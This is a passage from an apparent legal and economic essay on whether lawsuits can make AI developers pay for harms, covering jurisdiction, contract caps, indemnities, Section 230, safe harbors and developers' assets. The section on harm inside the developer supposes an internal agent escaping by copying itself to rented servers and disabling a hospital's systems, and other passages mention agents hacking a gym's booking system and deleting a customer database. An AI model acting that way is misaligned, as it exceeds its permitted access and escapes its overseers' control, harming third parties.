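Since the operator behind the grid attack is unknown, the victims would look for someone else to sue. Victims of cyberattacks have traditionally sued the company that let the hackers in, but the panelists in Saunders-Medina's summary thought these claims could shift to the developer whose AI system the hackers used. The companies that hosted or customized the model might share the blame, though Axios notes that open models make it harder to decide who should pay.

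An American court also needs jurisdiction over the developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a New Jersey worker lost four fingers to a metal-cutting machine made by a British company, which sold its machines in the United States through a distributor. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the company because it had not directed its business at that state. A Chinese developer that posted its weights on a website for anyone to download would make the same argument. A federal claim, such as the one the AI LEAD Act would create, would help somewhat, because a court hearing a federal claim can consider a foreign company's dealings with the whole country if no single state has jurisdiction.

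Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments, so victims who win a suit against a Chinese developer might be able to collect only from its assets outside China. Foreign governments are immune from most suits. When Missouri sued China over the Covid pandemic, an appeals court threw out its claims that China had let the virus spread. In 2025 a judge awarded the state about $24 billion on a remaining claim, that China had hoarded protective equipment, but China took no part in the case and rejected the judgment.

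For most of the world, the foreign developers are American. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's open models. If the chatbot gives patients false information, local courts can deal with the company, but it is unsettled whether Meta is also responsible.

Open release also leaves less evidence, because the developer has no record of what people ask a model on their own machines. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release, since victims will struggle to prove which model an attacker used. However, a developer that releases its weights without good reason risks being found negligent for the release itself.

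### Losses that courts do not count

Suppose the grid attack causes $1 billion in deaths, injuries and property damage, and $9 billion in lost business. Even if the victims proved everything else, they could probably recover only the $1 billion. Under the rule against recovery for pure economic loss, negligence law generally does not compensate people whose only loss is money. A restaurant could claim for food that spoiled in its freezers but not for sales it lost because customers stayed at home.

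Courts apply the rule even to large disasters when it is clear who caused them. A gas well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months from October 2015, and thousands of households moved out. Local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade, and in 2019 California's Supreme Court unanimously rejected their claims. Judges worry that financial losses spread without a natural limit, from the restaurant to its suppliers and then to the suppliers' landlords. The rule keeps litigation manageable, but it means a developer would ignore nine-tenths of the harm in this example.

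The bad advice costs savers $20 billion over ten years, more than the grid attack, and all of it is pure economic loss. The assistant's customers might have a claim under their contracts or consumer-protection law. But $400 each is too little to justify separate suits, and a court would let them sue together only if their cases had enough in common. They would also need to show that better advice would have made them richer, which is difficult because markets rise and fall for other reasons. Slow losses like these would be hard to trace, although *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* contrasts AI harms with the hard-to-trace harms of climate change.

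Some slow harms are not legal losses. If AI systems gradually took over decisions from elected officials, or drove a profession out of work by doing the job more cheaply, nobody would have suffered a wrong that tort law recognizes.

Time limits rule out more of the claims over harms that are slow to appear. American claimants typically have two or three years to sue, although many states count only from when the victim discovered the injury or should have discovered it. Some also bar product claims a fixed number of years after the sale, often ten or twelve, even if nobody could have known of the harm. Europe's new product liability directive sets a limit of ten years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Legislators can reopen expired claims, as New York did in 1986 when it gave DES victims an extra year to sue.

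### Work for the government

A developer may also escape liability because it was working for the government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed into the sea, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outward against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew of and the government did not.

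The protection would fit a model that a developer had retrained to detailed military requirements, but it fits a standard commercial model poorly. The Court suggested that it would not cover a stock helicopter that the government had ordered by model number. Developers now do both kinds of work, and OpenAI has installed one of its models at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos.

Victims of a weapon used in combat have even less chance. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, some of the families sued the makers of its computerized air-defense system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that the makers owed no duty to people whom American forces attacked in combat. Courts would probably also dismiss a suit against the makers of an AI system that misidentified a target in combat.

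### Harm that begins inside the developer

Some of the most dangerous systems may never reach a customer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that a model could escape or be stolen during development, and that outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI companies. Product liability fits such cases as poorly as it fits the break-ins of 2026, but negligence law still applies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding participating developers from claims over their users' misconduct, but would still leave them liable if an internal model escaped and harmed others.

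But victims have to know whom to sue. If a developer's internal AI agent copied itself to rented servers and disabled a hospital's computers a year later, the hospital would see only the failure, while the record of how it began would be on the developer's machines. Victims can normally demand a company's documents only after filing a suit, and since *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) federal judges have dismissed complaints that don't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible.

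*Acting with AI* treats the log of an agent's interactions as the main evidence for dividing blame. A good log could also settle much of the pandemic case by showing what the group asked, how the model answered and whether the developer's monitors raised an alarm. Companies must preserve such records once they expect a lawsuit, but before that they can often delete them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so officials may know about an escape when the victims do not.

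Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages for harmful incidents they failed to discover and disclose, though this would apply only in cases that came to light anyway. Claimants would also need experts to interpret the logs, and he notes that many of the best-qualified outsiders used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them.

### How much of the danger is left

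The strongest claim would arise if an American developer's own agent escaped, killed people or wrecked property, and left a clear log. The victims would have no criminal to blame, no foreign court to persuade and only one likely defendant. The next strongest would follow a cyberattack through a hosted American model, at least for deaths and physical damage. The pandemic claim depends on finding the conversation and on a lenient judge. Victims of the grid attack would have little hope of payment from the developer, and people harmed by the bad advice would have mainly consumer and contract claims.

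Nobody has measured what share of the feared scenarios could lead to a viable claim. It might be about half of the types of scenario, since some cyberattacks, some weapons cases and the smaller escapes could qualify, but almost none of the expected harm. If human extinction counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion, as in the earlier calculation, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $8 trillion. A 10% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack is an expected loss of $10 billion. Even if victims could recover every dollar of the cyberattack, lawsuits would cover only about 0.1% of the combined expected loss. The share would be far higher for someone who thinks AI cannot cause extinction.

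After human extinction, no one could collect damages or an insurance payout, or send anyone to prison. A disaster that destroyed the courts would have much the same effect. Only a payment due before the disaster, such as an insurance premium or the damages Weil proposes for near misses, could make a developer pay for any of that risk.

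## Contract terms and statutes that shift losses away from developers

Terms of service divide losses between a developer and the users who accept them, so a customer that could prove the developer was negligent may still recover very little. Legislators can also shift losses away from developers by barring certain claims or protecting companies that meet a standard. Such statutes can take rights from people who never agreed to any terms.

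### What users agree to

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supply their models "as is", which means they don't guarantee that an answer will be right or that an agent will follow its instructions. OpenAI does promise businesses that its services will broadly match its documentation.

All three companies also cap damages. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), an individual outside Europe can recover $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) count only six months' fees. Google (2026) counts 12 months' fees but sets the minimum at $200. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Google and $120 from Anthropic. These amounts would cover a small loss, such as the $31.43 that OpenAI's agent spent on eggs for a reporter, but not a large one, such as an emptied bank account.

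The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues it. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for every action Claude takes for them. Suppose Claude hacked a gym's booking system to get its user into a full class, as one Australian's AI agent allegedly did. If the gym sued Anthropic, the user would already have agreed to cover the company's costs.

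| Terms | Date | Cap on damages | Where disputes go | Indemnities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | January 2026 | 12 months' fees or $100 | Arbitration, no class actions | Only business users indemnify OpenAI |
| OpenAI, businesses | January 2026 | 12 months' fees | Arbitration, no class actions | OpenAI covers intellectual-property claims; the customer covers claims over its apps, content and misuse |
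| Anthropic, individuals | October 2025 | Six months' fees or $100 | San Francisco courts | The user covers almost any claim connected with their use |
| Anthropic, businesses | June 2025 | 12 months' fees | Arbitration, no class actions | Anthropic covers intellectual-property claims; the customer covers claims over its inputs and misuse |
| Google, individuals | July 2026 | 12 months' fees or $200 | Santa Clara courts | Only business users indemnify Google |
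| Google Cloud, businesses | October 2026 | 12 months' fees, or $5,000 for free services | Santa Clara courts | Google covers intellectual-property claims; the customer covers claims over its apps, data and misuse |

Clauses like these are common outside AI. ConductAtlas, a tracking service, has found the same general type on 281 of the 343 platforms it follows (*Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026). The terms also change often. ConductAtlas recorded that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its customers' indemnity to breaches involving AI agents.

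In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury. OpenAI lets individuals opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and anyone can still take a small claim to a small claims court. The ban on class actions matters more when many people each lose a little. In the earlier example, an assistant's bad advice cost 50 million savers $400 each. If the assistant were ChatGPT, its American users would have agreed not to sue together. OpenAI's terms group similar arbitration claims in batches of up to 50, so 50 million savers would need at least a million batches.

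Courts usually enforce class-action waivers. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule that would have let them bring a class action. Google's and Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause or class-action waiver, so their users could try to sue as a class, though the liability cap would still limit what each could recover.

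Arbitration also weakens the argument that small cases prepare the law for large ones. An arbitrator's decision usually stays private and doesn't bind any court. If customers' disputes over misbehaving AI agents all went to arbitration, a developer could keep telling judges that nobody had foreseen the problem.

### A customer that loses $50 million

Suppose an online retailer pays a developer $200,000 a year for an agent that manages its orders. The agent wrongly deletes the order database. The retailer spends $10 million on repairs and refunds and loses $40 million in profits while its site is down.

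The standard business terms of all three developers exclude lost profits, which removes $40 million of the claim. The cap of 12 months' fees then cuts the other $10 million to $200,000. Even if the retailer proved the developer was negligent, it would recover 0.4% of its loss. It would have to absorb the remaining $49.8 million or claim on its own insurance.

Some exceptions to the cap would change this result:

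| What happened | What the retailer could recover |
|---|---|
| The developer was negligent | $200,000 |
| The agent was a preview version from Google Cloud | $25,000 |
| The agent was a beta version under OpenAI's 2025 business terms | Nothing |
| The developer was grossly negligent, under OpenAI's business terms | Up to $50 million |
| The agent's output infringed a rival's copyright and the rival won $50 million from the retailer | Up to $50 million |

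Google Cloud limits its liability for preview products to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower. Such limits could matter a good deal, because developers often release new kinds of agent as previews while they are still learning how the agents fail.

OpenAI's business terms remove both the liability cap and the exclusion of lost profits in cases of gross negligence, which in California means a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable company would do. If the retailer had a one-in-ten chance of proving gross negligence, its expected recovery would be about $5.2 million, and all but $180,000 would come from this exception.

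Delta Air Lines is suing the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update disabled millions of computers in July 2024. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim for gross negligence.

The copyright exception exists because the developer's indemnity has no cap. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exempt only indemnities from the liability cap, and Anthropic's indemnity covers only claims that its service or output infringed someone's intellectual property. Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities to investors in its October 2026 prospectus. These indemnities give a developer good reason to be careful about where its training data comes from, but no reason to prevent losses they don't cover, such as an agent deleting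 a database.

The indemnities customers give developers are also uncapped. Suppose the agent also publishes the home addresses of the retailer's shoppers, who sue the developer and win $20 million. OpenAI's 2025 business terms required customers to cover claims related to their own applications and content, and counted the model's output as content. The retailer could owe OpenAI $20 million for a service that costs it $200,000 a year. California courts hesitate to make one company pay for another's active negligence unless the contract is very clear, so OpenAI might not recover the full amount. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower. It covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to forbidden uses, except to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

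### What the terms cannot do

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the terms of service they accepted don't limit the hospital's claim against the developer. Most people who would die in an engineered pandemic or lose power in an attack on the grid would also have no contract with the developer. Because catastrophic harm falls mostly on such people, a developer can't use contracts to avoid much of its liability for it.

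Many of those strangers would have chatbot accounts, however, and OpenAI's arbitration clause covers any claim relating to its services. A developer could argue that a pandemic victim who had used its chatbot for recipes had agreed to arbitrate. Disney made a similar argument in 2024 against a man whose wife had died after eating at a restaurant at its Florida resort. The company said he had to arbitrate because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service, but it dropped the argument after a public outcry. Judges would probably resist the developer's argument, since the victim's claim would have nothing to do with their own use of the chatbot.

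Warnings to users can weaken a third party's case. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host who had not accepted OpenAI's terms sued for defamation after ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned the journalist that ChatGPT's output could be false, so a reasonable reader would not have taken it as fact. This reasoning works for false statements because a warned reader may not believe them, but it is of little use against victims of a virus.

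The law overrides some contract terms even between a developer and its customer. All three companies chose California law for most customers outside Europe. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), California's Supreme Court held that a release could not excuse gross negligence. The case concerned a 14-year-old girl with disabilities who drowned at a city summer camp after her mother had signed the release. In 2025, in a dispute between two food companies, the same court held that a contract also cannot limit damages for deliberate injury. Anthropic's business terms contain no express exception for gross negligence, but they apply only as far as the law permits, so a court might well add one.

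Courts are also suspicious of terms that limit claims for physical injury. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the steering failed in a new car, injuring the buyer's wife. The sales contract limited the maker's responsibility to replacing defective parts, but New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit. Most American courts now ignore such limits when a defective new product injures someone. This rule applies only to products, so a developer can still argue that its model is a service. Many of the suits against chatbot companies involve teenagers, who can usually cancel contracts they made as minors.

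European consumers have more protection. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set no dollar cap on liability to consumers and let them sue in their local courts. Business users in Europe still face the $100 or 12-month cap. The EU's new product liability directive also forbids contracts from limiting the compensation an injured person can claim under it.

Users' contracts don't bind public officials either. The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement didn't stop a federal agency from suing on his behalf. California can therefore pursue its case against OpenAI regardless of the terms OpenAI's users have accepted.

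### The small company in the middle

Contract terms that shift losses away from developers matter most for companies that build products on someone else's model. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets pays a developer $50,000 a year for a model and uses it in a tool that helps clinics decide which patients need urgent care. The model misses a common warning sign, several patients die, and their families win a $30 million judgment against the firm. Under its contract, the firm can recover only $50,000 from the developer. It goes bankrupt, and the families receive about $1 million.

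The families could also sue the developer, since they never accepted its terms. If they won $30 million from the developer instead, the developer might demand the money back from the firm under an indemnity, but the firm would still have only $1 million. An indemnity from a small customer is worth little to a developer after a large disaster. The contract mainly protects the developer when the victims can't win compensation from it, perhaps because it is abroad or a judge decides that it owed them no duty.

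The maker of the Southeast Asian medical chatbot in Tran's example could be in the same position. Meta's license for its Llama models disclaims liability and requires companies that build on them to cover claims against Meta. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void such indemnities for frontier models, but it would still let developers cap what they owe their own business customers.

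### Whether caps are a fair bargain

A business customer that accepts a cap on the developer's liability gets a lower price in return. Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers like the retailer, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $50 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year per customer, and a developer that had to pay it would raise its price by at least that much. Some customers would rather pay less and take their own precautions. If the retailer could avoid most of the loss by spending $10,000 a year on backups, having the developer insure it instead would be wasteful.

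The cap also makes the developer's risk predictable. If a faulty update damaged all 1,000 customers in the same week, their losses could reach $50 billion. Under the cap, the developer would owe them at most $200 million, which is one year's revenue from them. A young company could survive a $200 million liability, perhaps with help from investors, but not a $50 billion one. Without caps, fewer new companies might enter the market, leaving customers to choose among a few very large developers.

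But the cap removes most of the developer's reason to prevent these losses. Suppose a $5 million improvement to the agent would halve the risk for every customer, preventing $25 million in expected losses a year. The developer's capped payments would fall by only $100,000 a year, so the developer would make the improvement only if customers noticed the difference and paid more for it. A large bank might test the agents before buying, or negotiate a higher cap. The retailer probably couldn't tell a 0.1% risk from a 0.05% one, and would be choosing among several developers with nearly identical terms.

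The case for liability caps is strongest when customers understand the risk and can limit the damage themselves. Only a statute can limit claims by strangers, and this argument doesn't support one, because strangers get no discount for carrying the risk.

### The disputed reach of Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects websites from most claims over what other people post. Someone defamed on an internet forum can sue the person who wrote the post but usually not the forum's owner. The law doesn't protect a company from claims over information that the company is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

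A chatbot composes its own sentences, which is the main reason to think Section 230 doesn't protect its developer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations. The politicians who wrote the law, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said it shouldn't cover generative AI. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied protection to a website that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, because the site had materially contributed to the alleged discrimination. A model that turned scattered research papers into workable instructions for growing a virus would seem to contribute much more.

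Developers could answer that a model responding to a user's request only rearranges what other people wrote, much as a search engine displays extracts from web pages. This argument is most convincing when the model quotes a page word for word. When Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss *Garcia*, it argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, and didn't rely on Section 230.

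Section 230 is unlikely to help a developer much if its agent causes an accident, such as by breaking into a computer, because that isn't publishing. It could be more useful to websites that host models uploaded by others. If a terrorist downloaded a dangerous model from such a site, the site would argue that someone else had provided it. Section 230 also doesn't block copyright claims, so it would not have spared Anthropic its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

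### Immunity for misuse by third parties

In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress go further and stop states from penalizing AI developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. Whether this would also block private claims for damages would depend on how Congress worded the law. Blocking them would be hard to reconcile with Bessent's view of developers' liability, unless he meant to exclude criminal misuse of the models.

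Congress gave gunmakers this kind of protection in 2005. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on that law to block Mexico's suit against American gun companies over weapons trafficked to drug cartels. The law still allows some claims over defective designs, but generally not when someone committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun.

A similar law for AI would bar the victims' claims in the pandemic example and after most cyberattacks carried out through a hosted model, no matter how careless the developer had been. Victims could still sue over an agent that escaped by itself, because there would be no third party to blame.

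Supporters of immunity argue that criminals should answer for their crimes, and that nobody can make a general-purpose tool that is useless to criminals. This is a good argument against strict liability for misuse but a weaker one against negligence liability, because a developer that took reasonable care already owes nothing under negligence. Immunity would spare careful developers the cost of proving their care, which can be considerable, but it would also protect developers that skipped inexpensive safeguards. Gunmakers are also further removed from crimes committed with their guns than a developer that hosts its own model is from crimes committed with it. Even if the police catch the criminals, they will seldom be able to pay for the harm.

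### Federal laws that override state law

Most tort law is state law, so Congress could take away victims' claims by overriding, or pre-empting, state rules on AI. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't override state law by itself, so the outcome depends on Congress and the courts.

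The effect of a federal pre-emption law on victims would depend on which state laws it overrode. A law that overrode only state statutes written for AI would leave ordinary negligence claims in place but remove new rights, such as those California has given children harmed by companion chatbots. A law that overrode every state rule affecting AI development might remove negligence claims too. If it did, and Congress provided no federal claim in exchange, injured people would have no legal claim.

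A federal safety rule may block lawsuits even when the statute behind it expressly preserves them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a crash argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. Under the federal car safety statute, complying with a safety standard didn't exempt anyone from liability under the common law, the rules made by judges. The Supreme Court still rejected her claim, by five votes to four, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal AI rule let developers choose among several ways of securing a model, a victim who argued that choosing one of them was negligent could face the same objection.

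### Protection for developers that meet a standard

A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets conditions set in advance. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, includes a limited one. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, or if it substantially follows the AI risk guidelines of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so this defense doesn't affect ordinary tort claims. Rewarding companies that find their own violations is sensible, since ordinary liability can discourage them from looking.

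The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its system made while a professional such as a doctor or lawyer was using it. To qualify, the developer would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails, and keep that information current. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct. The rationale is that informed doctors can catch the model's mistakes and should be liable for those they miss. That becomes less realistic as models outperform the people checking them, and the bill would leave a small medical practice bearing a risk that the developer may understand better.

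Safe harbors have the same attraction as caps, and they could also end lawsuits early. Suppose a start-up with $5 million in the bank faces a suit that would cost $3 million to defend. It might pay $2 million to settle even if it had done nothing wrong. A certificate that ended the case within weeks would remove this threat and might persuade investors to fund more start-ups. If the conditions were clear, developers would also know what they have to do, which they don't under current negligence law.

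Protecting certified developers from liability works only as well as the certification standard, and nobody yet has a test that can show a frontier model is safe. California's failed SB 813 would have relied on private bodies, which might have set lenient standards. If certification cost several million dollars, it would also favor the largest companies over the start-ups it was supposed to help.

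Legislators could, for example, limit a safe harbor to claims from incidents that cause less than $100 million in harm. This would protect start-ups from most ordinary lawsuits, while large developers would still face liability for a disaster. The start-ups would lose little from the limit, since a judgment above $100 million would bankrupt most of them anyway.

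## Can AI developers pay for a catastrophe?

A victim who overcomes every problem of proof and contract can still collect only what the developer can pay. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that this limit also weakens a company's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a company has assets A and could cause an accident that does harm H, where H is more than A. A court might order it to pay H, but it can lose only A, so it takes only as much care as an accident costing A would justify.

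### Why the size of the disaster stops mattering

Let x again be what a company spends on care, and p(x) the probability of an accident. The best x for society minimizes x + p(x)H, but a company under strict liability minimizes x + p(x)A. Each extra dollar of care saves the company only A/H of what it saves everyone, so the company spends too little. If doubling the spending on care always halved the chance of an accident, a company that could pay only a hundredth of H would spend a tenth of what is best for society.

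Suppose a $50 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. A developer worth $3 billion can lose at most $3 billion, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $30 million. The developer doesn't buy the precaution because it costs more than that.

Now suppose the accident would do $100 billion of harm. The precaution would prevent $1 billion of expected harm a year but still save the developer only $30 million. Once H exceeds A, further harm adds nothing to the developer's expected cost, so the developer also gains nothing by limiting the damage if the harm stays above A. For example, a system for shutting down escaped agents might reduce the harm from $100 billion to $10 billion, but a company with $3 billion would lose everything in both cases.

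Companies that can't pay for the harm they cause may also take on activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of harm. The AI model that earned $120 million a year would lose money for a developer that paid in full. Without the precaution, a developer worth $3 billion would expect to pay only $60 million a year in damages, so it would still make $60 million a year and keep selling the model. The public would bear the remaining $140 million a year of expected harm.

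Shavell finds that this problem is less severe under negligence, as Ramakrishnan's example of the $200 billion disaster also suggests. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, so the precaution is worth buying for any developer with more than $2.5 billion to lose, compared with $5 billion under strict liability. Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when precautions cost money. Whether care takes effort or money is unlikely to matter much here, because spending $50 million reduces what a $3 billion developer has to lose by less than 2%.

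A company in this position also has little reason to insure itself fully. If the $3 billion developer bought cover for the whole $10 billion, 70% of the premium would go towards losses it would never have had to pay.

### What the leading developers own

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, published a prospectus in October 2026, as required before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from it that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. An amended filing a week later put the commitments at $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

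Less is known about OpenAI, whose shares don't trade publicly. The OpenAI revenue below is a forecast cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). The values of Anthropic and Meta are based on Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

| Company | Cash and short-term investments | Revenue | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
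| Anthropic | $131 billion, before the share sale | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price |
| OpenAI | Not public; it raised $122 billion in a round that ended in March 2026 | $13 billion forecast for 2025 | $852 billion in March 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | About $127 billion at the end of 2025 | About $403 billion in 2025 | Over $2 trillion in mid-2025 |
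| Meta | About $82 billion at the end of 2025 | About $201 billion in 2025 | Somewhat over $1.5 trillion in November 2026 |

Anthropic could pay for a $1 billion accident with less than a week's revenue. A $100 billion judgment would take about three-quarters of the cash it held in October. With the money from the share sale, it could probably pay that judgment and still have enough for the $69.8 billion that AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) says it must pay suppliers within a year. Alphabet could also pay $100 billion, but Meta would have to borrow or sell shares to do so.

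None of these developers could come close to paying for a million deaths. Federal agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, which puts the loss at $10 trillion, nearly seven times Anthropic's value at its offer price. The Department of Transportation uses a figure above $13 million, which would put the loss above $13 trillion. Courts don't award damages on that basis, but even if relatives recovered an average of $1 million per death, the total would be $1 trillion, almost five times Anthropic's cash after the share sale.

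### What would be left for the victims

In Shavell's model, a company's assets, A, are both what its owners can lose and what its victims can collect. For an AI developer, victims could collect much less than the owners could lose. Anthropic's owners could lose about $1.5 trillion, but most of that is the value investors place on future profits, which the company may never earn if its models have just caused a disaster.

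Anthropic's prospectus warns that a harmful event could bring lawsuits and drive customers away, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). Its revenue could fall quickly because customers can leave at any time, while its computing bills would mostly stay the same. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, identifies this mismatch as a danger to investors, and it is equally a danger to anyone seeking damages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts the company's available funds at $146.6 billion. That figure includes money it could borrow, which may not be available after a catastrophe because lenders often reserve the right to refuse a borrower whose prospects have collapsed.

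A developer could try to raise the money by selling new shares, but its share price would probably be low when it needed to sell. Anthropic lost nearly $500 billion of market value in its first four days of trading without any disaster. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, attributes the loss to the company's two classes of shares, rising bond yields and doubts about profits. Trout expects AI start-ups to be "very judgment-proof or not at all", depending largely on whether investors still trust them after an accident.

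A fall in the share price still hurts the owners, which gives them a reason to be careful. But the size of the fall may have little to do with how much harm was done. Suppose a disaster cuts a developer's value from $1.5 trillion to $600 billion before any court hears a claim. The owners have already lost $900 billion, and a judgment for $6 trillion would cost them no more than one for $600 billion.

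Victims would also have to share the developer's remaining assets with its other creditors. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing contracts in the October filing and found that Anthropic couldn't cancel 70% of them. Suppose Anthropic went bankrupt with $150 billion left, owing $300 billion to victims and $450 billion to suppliers. If all these claims ranked equally, each creditor would get 20 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $60 billion. The suppliers would have to try to rent the computers to someone else, which would reduce their claims, but they might find few customers after an AI disaster. Google would be one of the largest creditors, since Anthropic has promised to spend $121.3 billion on its cloud services.

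Secured creditors, meaning lenders with collateral, are paid before accident victims, up to the value of that collateral. A company that expects large claims can exploit this by borrowing against its property and paying the money out to shareholders, although courts can sometimes reverse such payments. Leasing can protect assets from victims' claims entirely. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a separate company would buy chips designed by Google and lease them to Anthropic. If the deal went through, people harmed by Anthropic couldn't seize the chips, because Anthropic wouldn't own them.

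Apart from cash, a developer's most valuable assets are its models and its staff. Employees can leave for a competitor, since California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, and a model that has just helped cause a catastrophe may be impossible to sell.

### Shareholders, subsidiaries and bankruptcy

Shareholders normally risk only what they paid for their shares. Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, but if a disaster bankrupted it, victims couldn't ordinarily reach the rest of those companies' money. Courts sometimes set this protection aside, or "pierce the corporate veil", when owners have abused it, but they are reluctant to do so merely because a company is too poor to pay. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. Its owner had divided his fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000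 in insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable.

A large technology company could divide up its AI business in much the same way. If a parent worth $2 trillion put its riskiest agents in a subsidiary with $3 billion, the subsidiary would reject the $50 million precaution, although the parent could easily pay for the accident. To avoid liability, the parent would have to stay out of the subsidiary's decisions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent isn't liable just because it owns and controls a subsidiary, but is liable if it runs the polluting plant itself. An AI subsidiary that used its parent's researchers, data centers and models would find it hard to show that the parent had stayed out of its decisions.

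PitchBook (2026) describes Anthropic as a single corporation and OpenAI as a group of several entities. People harmed by OpenAI might therefore first have to establish which entity was responsible and what it owned.

Bankruptcy stops most lawsuits against a company and brings the claims before one court. This prevents the first few claimants from taking everything, but solvent companies have also tried to use bankruptcy to limit their losses. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved its liability for claims that its talcum powder caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court ended that case in 2023 because the subsidiary, which could call on about $61.5 billion from its parent, wasn't in financial distress.

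Owners can also take money out of a company before it goes bankrupt. The Sackler family withdrew about $11 billion from Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, in roughly the decade before its 2019 bankruptcy. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a bankruptcy court couldn't shield the family from opioid lawsuits without the claimants' consent.

The closest precedent for a large AI developer may be Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that entered bankruptcy in 2019 facing an estimated $30 billion in wildfire claims. It kept supplying electricity and settled with individual victims for $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. If an AI developer settled the same way, part of its victims' compensation would depend on the company continuing to sell its models.

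### How far the largest developers have something to lose

In 2025, Trout thought commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. He thought a sudden liability of that size was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, but could plausibly bankrupt start-ups, possibly including OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic was then earning revenue at a rate of about $2 billion a year. It now earns more than that every two weeks, and $20 billion would be about 15% of its October cash. The complaint that AI developers have nothing to lose therefore no longer applies to the largest ones, at least for harms up to around $100 billion.

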